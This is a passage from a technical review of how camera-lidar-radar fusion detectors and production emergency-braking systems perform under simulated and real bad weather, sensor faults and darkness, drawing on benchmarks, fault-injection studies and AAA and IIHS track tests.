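*MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared five fusion networks under ten corruptions of nuScenes and measured the share of the nuScenes detection score (NDS) that each network kept. NDS combines mAP with errors in the position, size, direction and speed of the predicted boxes.

All five models kept 93% to 99% of their score when the software darkened or overexposed the camera images, because the lidar was unaffected. In fog on both sensors, CMT kept 81%, SparseFusion 77%, TransFusion and BEVFusion 75%, and DeepInteraction 58%. In snow, all five kept between 75% and 83%.

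Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute the differences to the design and training of the networks. DeepInteraction mixes camera and lidar data early and gives them equal importance, so errors from either can spoil the result. SparseFusion detects objects in separate branches before merging the results. CMT trained on examples with one sensor missing at random, which forced it to learn to work with either one alone. But the five networks differ in many ways, so the comparison cannot prove which feature made them robust.

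Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, degraded one sensor at a time. They blurred parts of the camera images using dirt patterns from another dataset, which lowered BEVFusion's mAP from 68.5 to 65.7. Removing 90% of the lidar points at random lowered it to 50.1. Blurring lowered the camera-only score from 35.6 to 20.9, and removing points lowered the lidar-only score from 64.7 to 34.1. BEVFusion thus depends more on its lidar than on its cameras. The researchers did not test both sensors occluded at once, as can happen with spray.

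Newer networks have not removed this weakness. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) estimates how reliable each sensor is at every position around the car and weights its data to match. It scores 74.9 on clean nuScenes data, 5 points more than *RoboFusion* (2024). On nuScenes-C, it keeps almost its full score when only the camera images are noisy, for example 74.6 with one type of random noise, but the same type of noise in the lidar data lowers the score to 62.5.

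Most of the 5-point lead disappears in bad weather. MambaFusion scores 65.2 in snow, against 67.1 for *RoboFusion*, and 66.5 in fog, against 67.0. It is slightly ahead in rain and sunlight. Narayanan and colleagues report an average lead of 0.5 points in weather, but the scores in their table average to no lead. They attribute the poor result in snow to both sensors degrading at once, which leaves the network no reliable sensor to favour.

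### How well artificial weather matches real weather

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that simulated and real weather differ, but report that detectors perform consistently on both. However, two results in their table are hard to reconcile with measurements.

Simulated snow lowers the scores of the lidar detectors on nuScenes-C by at most 6%. In real heavy snow, a lidar network on K-Radar scored about half as high as in normal weather, probably because snow piled up on the lidar's window. A program that adds flakes to the air does not reproduce this buildup. If the buildup was the cause, nuScenes-C overstates how well lidar can back up cameras in snow.

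Simulated sunlight shows the opposite error. It barely affects three of the four camera detectors but lowers the lidar detectors' performance by 9% to 14%. On a real road, glare affects cameras far more than lidar.

The severity levels are also hard to translate into real conditions. Neither a score averaged over five levels nor the label "heavy" corresponds to a particular visibility. Beemelmanns and colleagues do give physical values for *MultiCorrupt*, with fog at visibilities of 300, 150 and 50 metres. By the Koschmieder relation, a dark object 50 metres away keeps 52%, 27% and 2% of its contrast at these levels, and its lidar echo keeps 27%, 7% and 0.04% of its strength. Averaging the three levels mixes fog in which a camera and a lidar still work at that distance with fog in which both can barely detect the object.

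The snowfall levels in *MultiCorrupt* are 5, 35 and 70 millimetres per hour. If these are depths of fresh snow, the highest is seven times K-Radar's threshold for heavy snow. But meteorologists usually measure snowfall as melted water, and 70 millimetres of water would make roughly 70 centimetres of fresh snow in an hour, far more than any ordinary snowstorm produces.

Artificial fog added to both camera and lidar data may not represent the same fog. The image effects in nuScenes-C come from tests on ordinary photographs, which contain no distance information, so the fog in its images cannot thicken with distance as real fog does. The simulated lidar fog does depend on distance. Ding and colleagues took their lidar fog from one benchmark and their camera fog from another, and matched them only by the labels "light", "moderate" and "heavy". In their test, heavy fog reduced BEVFusion's performance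 twice as much when applied to the lidar as when applied to the cameras, but part of this difference could be due to denser simulated fog in the lidar data. Beemelmanns and colleagues avoided much of this problem by converting the settings of their lidar fog into settings for the image fog.

Different ways of simulating weather can reverse which condition appears worse for a network. On nuScenes-C, BEVFusion does worse in fog (54.1) than in snow (62.8). In the joint test by Ding and colleagues, it does worse in snow (56.4) than in fog (58.9), although its score on clean data is the same in both tests. Their "heavy" fog also lowers its score less than the average fog on nuScenes-C does.

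All these benchmarks corrupt only camera and lidar data, and the detectors they compare use no radar. The tests therefore don't measure how well radar, the sensor that fog affects least, would make up for the losses of the other two. The cars that recorded nuScenes carried radars, but these are so weak that a test using them would probably underestimate what a modern 4D radar can contribute.

### Methods tuned to a benchmark

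A network can also improve its score by learning to handle simulated conditions. In *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) added a small correction module to existing fusion networks and trained it on artificially degraded data. The module raised BEVFusion's nuScenes-C score from 54.1 to 67.9 in fog, close to the 69.5 it reached on clean data. The gain was only 2.7 points in snow and 1.2 in sunlight.

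The module added no sensor and no new information about the scene, so most of what BEVFusion lost in the simulated fog must still have been in the data, but the original network failed to use it. No correction module can restore a signal that dense real fog has removed. The training examples also included lidar data with distant points missing, which resembles the effect of simulated fog, so part of the gain may come from this similarity.

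Dong, Thakkar and colleagues also degraded the camera and the lidar independently during training, each with a probability of 30%, so 42% of the examples had one degraded sensor and only 9% had both. Training on examples in which the same simulated fog affects both sensors would better prepare a network for a common-cause failure.

Researchers can check whether such gains carry over by testing on real fog. According to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025), the DENSE dataset contains recordings from more than 10,000 kilometres of driving in northern Europe, including fog with visibility of 20 to 100 metres. But Dong and colleagues point out that datasets of real bad weather come from different cities, vehicles and sensors than the large training datasets. If a detector does badly on them, the weather may be only one reason.

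## Experiments on fusion as a single point of failure

In KITTI-C's simulated fog, two detectors that fuse camera and lidar data did worse than all six lidar-only detectors, so adding camera images hurt performance overall. A weak sensor can degrade a fused system in several ways, most of which also occur outside the laboratory.

### How a fused detector can do worse than its best sensor

The simplest form of fusion is a weighted average of two measurements. Suppose a camera and a radar both measure the sideways position of a car ahead. In clear air the camera's typical error is 0.2 metres and the radar's is 0.4, and the errors are independent. The best weights are proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the typical error, so the camera gets 0.8 and the radar 0.2. The error of the average is then

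√((0.8 × 0.2)² + (0.2 × 0.4)²) = 0.18 metres

which is better than either sensor alone. Now suppose fog raises the camera's error to 2 metres. With the old weights, the error of the average rises to 1.6 metres, enough to place the car in the wrong lane, although the radar alone would be off by only 0.4. With weights recalculated for fog, the camera gets 0.04 and the error is 0.39 metres. Adding a sensor therefore does no harm if the weights match its current quality, but fixed weights can make the result much worse than the better sensor.

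*SB-BEVFusion* (Essl, Moscati and colleagues, 2026) describes how the same problem arises inside BEVFusion, a common network for fusing camera and lidar data. The network divides the ground around the car into a grid, seen from above. For each grid cell, one set of layers computes a list of numbers from the lidar points, and another computes a list from the camera images. The network joins the two lists end to end, and shared layers multiply the numbers by weights that stay fixed after training and add up the products. The layers that output the bounding boxes receive only these sums.

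Essl and colleagues' own version averages the camera's and lidar's lists. Suppose a cell contains a pedestrian, and one number in each list measures how strongly that sensor's data indicates her. On a clear day both numbers are 0.8, so the average is 0.8, well above a detection threshold of 0.5. In fog the camera's number falls to 0.1 and the lidar's to 0.6. The lidar alone would still detect her, but the average is 0.35, so the network misses her. Later layers cannot recover the lidar's stronger reading from the average, because two inputs of 0.35 would have produced the same result. A real cell holds many numbers, and joining the lists preserves more information than averaging them, but the network still learns its weights from data in which the camera usually worked.

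If the network took the larger of the two numbers, it would detect this pedestrian, but it would also react to false readings from a single sensor. If laser light scattered back from the fog produces a lidar value of 0.7 in an empty cell and the camera value is 0, the average is 0.35 and the network ignores it. The maximum is 0.7, so the car brakes even though the cell is empty.

Some fusion detectors use only one sensor to choose candidate objects. TransFusion chooses them from lidar data, then gathers evidence about them from camera images. A pedestrian who returns no lidar points may therefore never become a candidate, even if the cameras show her clearly.

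Software that merges each sensor's finished detections can also choose the wrong one. Suppose the radar correctly measures a stopped car 30 metres ahead, while a camera dazzled by the sun places it at 80 metres. A program that always uses the camera's distance will brake too late. Zhong and colleagues, who developed the test method FusED, identified errors caused by integrating sensor data incorrectly, according to *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025).

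A perception system can fail even when every sensor works, because it relies on shared alignment, timing and hardware. To combine the sensors' data correctly, software needs the exact direction of each sensor and the exact time of each measurement. If a lidar is turned one degree to the side, an object 50 metres away appears 0.87 metres from its true position, more than the width of a pedestrian. If the lidar data arrives 0.2 seconds late and an oncoming car is closing at 100 kilometres per hour, the car appears 5.6 metres farther away than it is. If a single computer runs every network, its failure would stop all of them.

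### Removing one sensor

The nuScenes-R benchmark, by Yu, Tao and colleagues, tests fused detectors with parts of the sensor data missing or damaged. Thai, Ly and colleagues (2026) compiled results for seven detectors in *Repair Before You Fuse*. They ran MoME themselves and took the other results from earlier publications. The table shows mAP, with a dash where they give no value.

| Detector | All data | No camera images | No lidar data | Lidar covers only 120° | Lidar has only 4 beams |
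|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 66.9 | 61.6 | 0.0 | 20.3 | – |
| SparseFusion | 71.0 | 59.7 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 49.8 |
| UniTR | 70.5 | 60.4 | 0.1 | 22.4 | 47.7 |
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 58.2 | 35.0 | 35.9 | 45.1 |
| CMT | 70.3 | 61.7 | 38.3 | 43.9 | 54.9 |
| MetaBEV | 68.0 | 63.6 | 39.0 | – | – |
| MoME | 71.2 | 63.2 | 42.4 | 48.2 | 54.8 |

Every detector keeps at least 84% of its score without the cameras. Without the lidar, TransFusion, SparseFusion and UniTR detect practically nothing, although all six cameras still work. The lidar is a single point of failure for these three detectors, and a much simpler camera system would do better than they do after they lose it. BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, scored 41.7 on clean nuScenes data.

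The test with a narrow lidar sector is closer to what mud on part of the window might cause. With the lidar limited to 120 degrees, a third of the full circle, the same three detectors keep 30% to 34% of their scores. They seem to detect objects only where the lidar still works, even though the cameras cover the whole surroundings. SparseFusion's result is surprising because it searches for objects in separate camera and lidar branches before merging them, a design that seemed to help it in simulated fog. Separate branches are evidently not enough to make detection with the cameras independent of the lidar.

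The other four detectors were better prepared for a missing sensor. CMT was trained on examples with a sensor missing, and UniBEV, MetaBEV and MoME were designed to work with whatever sensors were available. Even so, without lidar each of them loses more than 28 points and scores at most 42.4, about the same as BEVFormer.

Essl and colleagues ran a similar test on BEVFusion. Its mAP was 66.9 with both sensors, 56.4 with only the lidar and 1.1 with only the cameras. Kumar and colleagues had measured 64.7 for a lidar-only version and 35.6 for a camera-only version. The cameras therefore supplied enough information for a score of 35.6, but the shared layers, which had always received lidar data during training, could not use it. The two studies used slightly different versions of BEVFusion, but that can hardly explain a gap of 34.5 points.

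A bad input can also be worse than none. Thai and colleagues tested MoME with simulated crosstalk, in which laser pulses from other vehicles' lidars create false points. At the second of five severity levels, its mAP fell to 10.8, compared with 42.4 when they removed the lidar data. Three other fused detectors scored between 67 and 69 under crosstalk, averaged over all five levels, so the weakness is specific to MoME. But it shows that a test with a missing sensor does not predict how a detector will perform when that sensor delivers bad data.

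Bad weather usually degrades sensor data without interrupting it. A camera in fog still delivers an image of the right size at the right time, so software that only checks for missing images does not raise an alarm.

### Faults in a complete driving system

A lower mAP does not always lead to a dangerous manoeuvre, because a car can miss many distant objects and still drive safely if it detects the nearest one. Tian and colleagues therefore tested the whole of Apollo, a self-driving system that Baidu also uses commercially. Apollo uses late fusion, processing camera and lidar data in separate networks and then combining the results.

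Tian and colleagues' tool, FADE, simulates 16 kinds of camera fault and 8 kinds of lidar fault. It runs 100 simulated traffic scenarios with and without each fault, and counts only those in which Apollo drives safely without it. A search program then varies the details of the fault, such as the length and angle of rain streaks on the lens, and keeps the versions that bring the car closest to a collision or push it farthest from its normal path. Collisions, speeding, running a red light, obstructing others and failing to reach the destination all count as safety violations. Tian and colleagues repeated the whole experiment ten times.

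The table shows the average number of the 100 scenarios in which a fault led to safety violations.

| Fault | In the camera | In the lidar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor tilted | 0.6 | 95.0 |
| Sensor out of position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Rain, snow or mud on the sensor | 10.2 to 24.9 | 85.8 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Apollo tolerated many camera faults, such as dust (1.8) or mist on the lens (0.2), but every lidar fault caused violations in more than half of the scenarios. Tian and colleagues explain that Apollo takes the positions of obstacles directly from the lidar and uses the camera mainly to classify them. A tilted camera therefore does little damage, while a tilted lidar puts every obstacle in the wrong place. Although Apollo's late fusion combines two networks, the lidar is its only reliable source of distances.

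Traffic-light recognition instead depends on the camera, because a lidar does not measure colour. When a fault in the camera's colour balance gave the image a reddish tint, as can happen at sunset, Apollo mistook green lights for red and stopped. With a yellowish tint, it mistook yellow lights for green and drove through. One sensor in a fused system can thus be a single point of failure for one task and a useful backup for another.

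Tian and colleagues assumed that unrelated faults rarely occur together, but they tested faults with a shared cause. They report that strong light on both sensors significantly increased the number of violations, because neither sensor could supply the information the other had lost. Bumpy roads that moved both sensors caused violations in 95.9 scenarios, hardly more than a tilted lidar alone caused.

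Rain on both sensors caused violations in only 38.7 scenarios, less than half as many as contamination of the lidar alone. Losing some of the camera's data as well should not make the car safer, so the lidar contamination was probably milder in the joint test. Fog on both sensors, which the researchers took from an older benchmark, caused violations in only 0.3 scenarios. The fog's visibility is not stated, so it is unclear whether Apollo copes well with fog or the fog was too thin.

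The search program looks for the most harmful version of each fault, which may be much rarer on the road than the average one, so these numbers are not accident rates. Random versions of the same faults caused far fewer violations. The counts still show where Apollo is vulnerable. The researchers also tried to reproduce some of the failures with a real car, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. They stuck paper and confetti on the camera lens, tilted and moved the lidar, and shone a bright torch at both sensors.

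For each fault, the researchers repeated 10 failures from the simulation on a real car, in five rounds. On average, the real car also failed in 60% of the cases with a covered lens, 62% with confetti, about 80% with a moved or tilted lidar, and 92% with strong light on both sensors. Strong light, the shared cause, therefore transferred best from simulation to the real car. However, a torch held at a chosen angle is a much more controlled disturbance than low sun on a wet road.

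### Weather combined with wear, miscalibration or late data

Strong light disables healthy sensors, but real cars also age. Possenti and colleagues sort sensor faults by origin into five classes:

- Hardware faults are damage or wear in the sensor, such as a cracked lens or a weakening laser.
- Environmental faults come from outside, such as fog, glare or dirt.
- Calibration faults are errors in the settings that describe how a sensor measures and where it points.
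- Software faults occur in the sensor's own programs, which may delay, lose or mislabel data before any detection network receives it.
- Synergistic faults arise when several of these causes interact.

Possenti and colleagues argue that redundancy works reasonably well against isolated environmental effects. For example, direct sunlight may blind the camera while the radar still measures distances. The benefit depends on which sensors the car has. If it has only cameras and lidar, fog alone weakens both.

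In their view, redundancy can fail when software or calibration faults distort the data, because each sensor still appears healthy. If a lidar has shifted, a fusion network cannot solve the problem by giving more weight to the better signal, since both signals may be strong but disagree about where the object is. A frozen camera can be just as hard to notice. Possenti and colleagues' fault-injection software imitates one by repeating the last good image, which might show an empty road.

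Weather can make sensor faults worse. A small crack in the lens lets in moisture, and on a cold morning the condensation scatters light around the crack. Fog and a worn lidar scanner can together produce changing blind spots that are hard to tell from ordinary gaps in the data. Software can detect a lidar that has shifted out of position by comparing its bounding boxes with the camera's, but this is harder in fog because the camera loses the distant boxes that would reveal the shift.

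Possenti and colleagues derived these combinations by pairing faults from the other classes and did not measure how often they occur. Their software reproduces the symptoms, but they have not yet calibrated its settings against damaged sensors. The combinations are plausible, but it is still a hypothesis that they occur in cars on the road.

Essl and colleagues measured how fusion performs when camera and lidar data don't line up in space or time. BEVFusion's nuScenes detection score (NDS) fell from 70.3 on clean data to 42.4 when the two sensors were badly misaligned and to 46.8 when they were badly out of sync. Each was a loss of a third or more, even though both sensors were working and the air was clear. They did not test misalignment combined with fog.

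### Remedies and what they give up

The most direct remedy is to train a network for the loss of a sensor. Essl and colleagues trained BEVFusion's shared layers on three versions of every example, with both sensors, with only the lidar and with only the cameras. If one sensor is missing, their network skips the averaging and passes on the other sensor's features unchanged. The lidar-only score rose from 56.4 to 64.5, almost matching a network built for lidar alone, and the camera-only score rose from 1.1 to 20.0. With both sensors, mAP rose by half a point and NDS fell by 0.6.

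The gain was much smaller for sensors that were present but degraded. In the heaviest fog, NDS rose only from 34.5 to 35.7. Essl and colleagues call this test "Camera Fog" and do not state whether the lidar data also contained fog. Either way, the network received a camera image and still averaged it with the lidar data. To benefit from the training, the car would need other software that recognises a fogged image and marks the camera as missing. An error in that software would disable a working camera or leave a fogged one in use.

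Essl and colleagues also tried other ways of combining the two lists, including taking the larger number and having the network look up relevant camera data for each lidar cell. Across five kinds of corruption, averaging the lists kept a mean of 76.8% of the clean NDS, compared with 75.9% for taking the maximum, 75.4% for the lookup method and 74.9% for the original BEVFusion. These differences are small, so the exact formula for merging matters less than what the network was exposed to in training.

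MoME has three specialist sub-networks, one for camera data, one for lidar data and one for both, and a router assigns each candidate object to one of them. It had the highest mAP of the seven detectors in three of the six nuScenes-R failure tests, including the complete loss of lidar data. But the router is a new shared part, and the score of 10.8 under crosstalk suggests that it can assign objects very poorly when the inputs are faulty. MoME is also slow, taking about a quarter of a second per scene on Thai and colleagues' computer, during which a car at 100 kilometres per hour travels about seven metres. Faster hardware would help, but a car has limited space and power for it.

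Thai and colleagues left existing detectors unchanged and added small modules that correct the camera and lidar features just before fusion. The modules initially have no effect, then learn from artificially degraded data which corrections improve the detections. Focals Conv was one of the two fused detectors that did badly in fog. On KITTI-C, the modules raised its score from 45.1 to 60.3 in fog, from 34.6 to 54.7 in snow and from 42.0 to 62.2 in rain. They added only 3.5 milliseconds to its processing time of 43.5 milliseconds.

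Even so, the repaired detector scores lower in fog than five of the six lidar-only detectors that Dong and colleagues tested, and it would have done better without its camera. On nuScenes-R, the modules raised MoME's average score across six sensor failures by only half a point and lowered its score on clean data by about as much. They also slightly lowered its score when the lidar was missing. As Thai and colleagues acknowledge, the modules can use information that remains in the data but cannot replace a missing sensor.

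They also degraded camera and lidar independently during training, so the modules were trained on joint degradation only by chance. All the methods so far keep the shared fusion layers, so one error can still spoil the result for every sensor.

Late fusion avoids shared layers, so if each sensor has a network that can detect pedestrians on its own, one bad image cannot corrupt the lidar's detections. Apollo shows that this is not enough when the channels have different abilities. Late fusion also misses objects, such as the pedestrian on the misty evening, whose weak signals add up to a detection only when one network processes them together.

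The designer also has to decide what the car should do when the channels disagree. Suppose each of two channels independently misses 1% of pedestrians and reports a pedestrian who isn't there once every 100 hours. If the car brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian, it misses only 0.01% of them but brakes needlessly every 50 hours. If it brakes only when both channels report one, it almost never brakes needlessly, but it misses about 2% of pedestrians, twice as many as with one channel.

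Weast's design separates the sensors more than late fusion does, with one complete subsystem for cameras and another for radar and lidar. Weast objected to a single fused channel because sensors that point in the same direction are not necessarily independent. If the system needs all three sensors for an accurate picture, mud on the front camera makes the whole picture unreliable.

Separate subsystems limit such damage, and engineers can test each one alone. In fog, however, the car has to rely mostly on the radar, which gets no help from the faint camera image. The radar would have to classify objects and locate them precisely, which are the tasks radars do worst. The manufacturer must also develop two systems that are each good enough to drive, and on clear days the car may detect less than it would if it fused the same sensors.

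Weast considered ghosts a minor problem, because unnecessary braking is uncomfortable but does not cause a crash as long as other drivers keep a safe distance. This would justify braking whenever either subsystem detects something. But Weast also wrote that human drivers often follow too closely, so frequent false alarms would cause some rear-end collisions.

### The dispute over conflicting sensors

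Tesla took the opposite approach and used fewer types of sensor. It stopped fitting radar in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, according to Electrek (2026), and its robotaxis use only cameras. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, justified removing radar by claiming that vision had become so good that "radar actually reduced SNR", the signal-to-noise ratio, as quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. In 2025 he added that lidar and radar reduce safety through "sensor contention". Electrek (2025) quotes him as asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?", and reports that Tesla engineers tried to persuade him to keep the radar.

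The experiments partly support Musk's argument. Adding sensors has lowered the scores of several fused detectors, and a program with fixed weights does worse when one of its inputs is noisy. The radar that Tesla removed may also have been poor. Radar detectors on nuScenes, whose cars carried an older type of radar, scored only 4.9 in 2022. If the software gave such a radar too much weight, removing it could well have improved the car's performance in clear weather.

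But this does not mean that cameras alone are safer. In the weather tests, the camera often spoiled the result, so the same argument would favour removing the camera. When two sensors disagree, at least one is wrong. Removing one sensor ends the disagreement but does not correct the other's errors, and the car loses a warning sign.

Musk's question also has an answer in probability theory. Suppose that a pedestrian is present in 1,000 of every million moments. As in the earlier example with two cameras, the camera misses one pedestrian in 10,000 in clear air and one in 10 in fog. The radar misses one in 1,000 and reports a pedestrian in one of every 1,000 moments when none is present. Sometimes the radar reports a pedestrian but the camera does not.

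In clear air, the radar detects a pedestrian that the camera does not about 1,000 times per million moments. Nearly all of these detections are false, and only 0.1 per million moments are real pedestrians. The radar is therefore wrong in 9,999 of 10,000 such disagreements, and the system should trust the camera. In fog there are still about 1,000 false detections, but also 100 real pedestrians whom the camera missed. The radar is now right in about one of 11 disagreements, which is enough reason to slow down.

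Which sensor to trust therefore depends on the weather, and it is hard to determine how well each sensor is working at a given moment. A fixed rule favouring the camera would be right nearly all the time but wrong in exactly the conditions where a backup is needed. In Paek and Kong's experiment on K-Radar, radar and lidar together did better in heavy snow than either did alone, which showed that a network can learn to adjust.

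Musk also claimed that sensor contention is why robotaxis from Waymo, Tesla's main rival, cannot drive on motorways. Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing them on motorways in Phoenix since 2024 with an employee behind the wheel, though not yet with paying passengers. The claim is therefore false as stated and is not evidence about sensor fusion.

Jalopnik objects that poor visibility has little effect on radar or lidar. Physics and test results support this for radar, but not for lidar in fog.

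According to Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov accepts that people drive with their eyes alone, and considers cameras a reasonable choice for a driver-assistance product or for roughly matching human drivers. But he expects progress with weak sensors to level off too early for a car that should be much safer than people. He describes cameras, lidar and radar as complementary and "not backups to each other", because together they give a much better picture than any one of them.

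This argument supports fusion more than redundancy. If Waymo's sensors only work well as a group, they form one channel, and the experiments on missing sensors show how such a channel can fail. Dolgov does say that having several sensors gives some protection, for example when a leaf covers a camera. But fog is a harder case because it can affect several sensors at once, while a leaf affects only one.

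Asianet Newsable's *TSLA Stock’s 3-Week Rally Faces A Test* reports that Pierre Ferragu, an analyst who recommends Tesla's shares, thinks Waymo added lidar and radar to compensate for cameras that misinterpret a scene, and that better AI is reducing that risk. He has a point about misinterpretation, since Dong, Thakkar and colleagues recovered most of the performance BEVFusion lost in simulated fog by improving only the software. But software cannot make a pedestrian visible again once their contrast has fallen below the camera's noise.

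DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk'tan robotaksi itirafı* reports that Elon Musk said detecting objects such as cats in low light is one of the main problems that keep Tesla from extending its robotaxis' night hours. Earlier in 2026, he had said that Tesla's cameras could see their surroundings even at night or in strong glare. A lidar provides its own light and would detect a grey cat on grey asphalt by its shape. Waymo's sixth-generation system has 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, but a Waymo car has run over a cat. After detecting an animal, a car also has to predict its movements and stop in time.

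## Production cars in darkness and rain: track tests and crash statistics

Outsiders can rarely test a robotaxi, but anyone can buy an ordinary car and test it on a track with a dummy pedestrian. Many new cars have automatic emergency braking, which warns the driver of an imminent collision and brakes if the driver does not react. The typical system combines a radar behind the grille with one or two cameras behind the windscreen, according to *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019), a test report from the American Automobile Association. Testers record when the car warns, when it brakes and whether it hits the dummy. They don't see what each sensor detected, so they must infer which one failed.

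### Pedestrians crossing in the dark

In 2019, AAA tested a Chevrolet Malibu, a Honda Accord, a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry. A motorised platform moved an adult dummy with swinging legs across the road at walking pace, timed so that a car that did not slow down would hit it. In daylight at 20 mph (32 km/h), every car displayed a warning on every run, and the cars avoided the dummy in 40% of runs. At night, the testers drove each car towards the dummy four times at 25 mph (40 km/h) on an unlit road with the headlights on low beam. No car warned or braked in any of the 16 runs.

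Darkness does not weaken a radar echo, and the dummy reflects radio waves much as a person does. Tesla still fitted radar in 2019, so at least one of the four cars probably received a usable echo and did not respond to it. The manufacturers knew about the weakness, since each car's owner's manual warned that the system might not detect pedestrians at night.

AAA repeated the night test with 2024 and 2025 versions of the same models in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), and this time the cars avoided the dummy in 12 of 20 runs. The testers now lifted their foot off the accelerator after a warning, which slows the car a little, but that can't explain the improvement because the 2019 cars never gave a warning at night. The table shows the results for each car, with warning distances averaged over the runs in which the car gave a warning.

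| Car | Warning distance by day | Warning distance at night | Dummy avoided by day | Dummy avoided at night | Avoided at night, high-visibility clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 18.0 m | 9.5 m | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 22.0 m | 22.3 m | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 18.5 m | 10.8 m | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 25.2 m | 25.5 m | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

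A car at 25 mph needs about 6.3 metres to stop at full braking, and the brakes take a moment to build up force. By day, the Accord and the Malibu had plenty of room to stop. At night they warned at little more than half the distance, and in three of the ten runs they did not react at all. The Camry and the Model 3 warned as early in the dark as by day, so low-beam headlights supply enough light for some systems at this speed. But each car used its own headlights, which may partly explain the Camry's success.

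Cars that detected the dummy did not always brake properly. In two night runs the Malibu began to brake at almost the same distance, 8.8 and 8.9 metres. It stopped in one, but in the other it braked less hard and hit the dummy at 35 km/h. By day, the Model 3 warned in all five runs, at 24 metres or more, but never applied its emergency brakes. It slowed only because its electric motor brakes the car when the driver releases the accelerator. AAA described this motor braking as sufficient to avoid impact, although the car hit the dummy in two of the five runs, at about 26 km/h.

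### Clothing that makes people easier to see

AAA also dressed the dummy in the fluorescent, reflective shirt and trousers that roadworkers wear. The cars avoided it in 13 of 20 night runs, compared with 12 in ordinary clothes, but the Malibu improved while the Accord stopped reacting altogether. Five runs per car is a small sample, and a car that avoids the dummy 45% of the time would still hit it in all five runs about once in 20 such tests.

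A separate test of another Honda makes it less likely that the result was due to chance. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Each car drove at 40 km/h towards a dummy on a crosswalk. The dummy wore white clothes, black clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective running jacket or reflective strips at the joints. The light on the crosswalk was 0, 10 or 20 lux. American highway authorities recommend 20 lux.

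The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its 55 trials, the Mazda in 88% of 59 and the Subaru in 2% of 53. The Honda never slowed for the jacket or the strips at any lamp brightness. The Mazda slowed for the jacket but not the strips.

Reflective strips return more of the headlights' light to the camera than black cloth does, so a weak signal cannot explain these misses. Kidd and Spivey suggest that the software may have interpreted the strips as separate pieces instead of a person. They conclude more generally that either the hardware is insufficient or the detection algorithms are too brittle. Brittle algorithms fit the strip results better, because the extra light made detection worse.

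The Mazda's results with black clothing suggest a shortage of light instead. On average, it slowed by 30% with low beams and 68% with high beams on an unlit crosswalk, and by 84% with low beams and 20 lux of street lighting. The car thus seems to have been limited by its camera's signal when the pedestrian wore black and by its software with another outfit.

High beams also helped in a much larger sample. Kidd, Riexinger and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrian automatic emergency braking responses to a stationary or crossing adult mannequin*, analysed 5,894 IIHS trials of 212 vehicles from model years 2018 to 2023. On average, the cars braked later and lost less speed at night with low beams than by day or with high beams. But the researchers left out every trial in which the car did not brake, so their averages probably understate the harm done by darkness.

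In IIHS's first nighttime ratings, reported in *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake*, the cars that received no credit hardly slowed in several scenarios, even with high beams. The 2022 Camry earned the top rating and the 2022 Accord the second-best. When AAA tested later versions of both cars in the dark, the Camry did well and the Accord did not, so a good rating for one model year may not carry over to the next version or to a different test.

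### Water on the windscreen

In tests for AAA's *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021), four 2020 cars (a Buick Enclave, a Hyundai Santa Fe, a Toyota RAV4 and a Volkswagen Tiguan) approached a stationary dummy car in daylight, on dry asphalt. Testers imitated rain by spraying a litre of water a minute over the whole windscreen while the wipers ran. By a rough estimate, a car at the test speeds would collect that much in heavy rain.

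With the spray on, 17% of the runs at 25 mph and 33% of those at 35 mph (56 km/h) ended in a collision. AAA planned four runs per car at each speed and reported results for three cars, so these figures probably represent 2 and 4 collisions out of 12. Lane keeping, which depends on cameras because radar can't detect painted lines, did worse, with the cars crossing a lane marking in 69% of runs with spray. A windscreen stamped with spots of insects and dirt caused no collisions.

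The spray reached only the cameras. AAA left the radars dry, partly because their positions differ from car to car and partly because it expected rain to affect them little. There were no drops in the air between the car and its target, and no water on the road to lengthen the braking distance. The collisions therefore show what a wet windscreen alone can do to a braking system, but the tests did not measure the effect of rain that weakens the camera and the radar together.

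A dry radar facing a car-sized target should have been an excellent backup to the camera. AAA learned only after the tests that the Tiguan's emergency braking uses radar alone, and left its braking results out of the report. Those results would have been a useful control. If the Tiguan had stopped every time, that would have suggested the other three cars hit the target because their software depended on the camera.

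The Truth About Cars' *Rain or Shine* (2021) quotes AAA as saying that some systems may warn the driver or switch off in extreme situations, but that none did under the test conditions.

### Fewer crashes, except on unlit roads

Crash records cover real pedestrians, real speeds and far more cars than any track test. Cicchino (2022), in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, compared cars with and without pedestrian braking within models that offered it as an optional extra. This removes differences between models, though people who pay for a safety option may also drive more carefully.

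She used two methods. The first divides the number of pedestrian crashes by the number of years the cars were insured, which accounts for how many cars there are but not for how much of their driving happens in the dark. The second, quasi-induced exposure, uses a type of crash that the braking system cannot influence as a stand-in for the amount of driving.

Suppose that cars with the system have 70 pedestrian crashes and 1,000 crashes in which another car hits them from behind, while cars without it have 100 and 1,000. The odds ratio is

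(70 / 1,000) / (100 / 1,000) = 0.7

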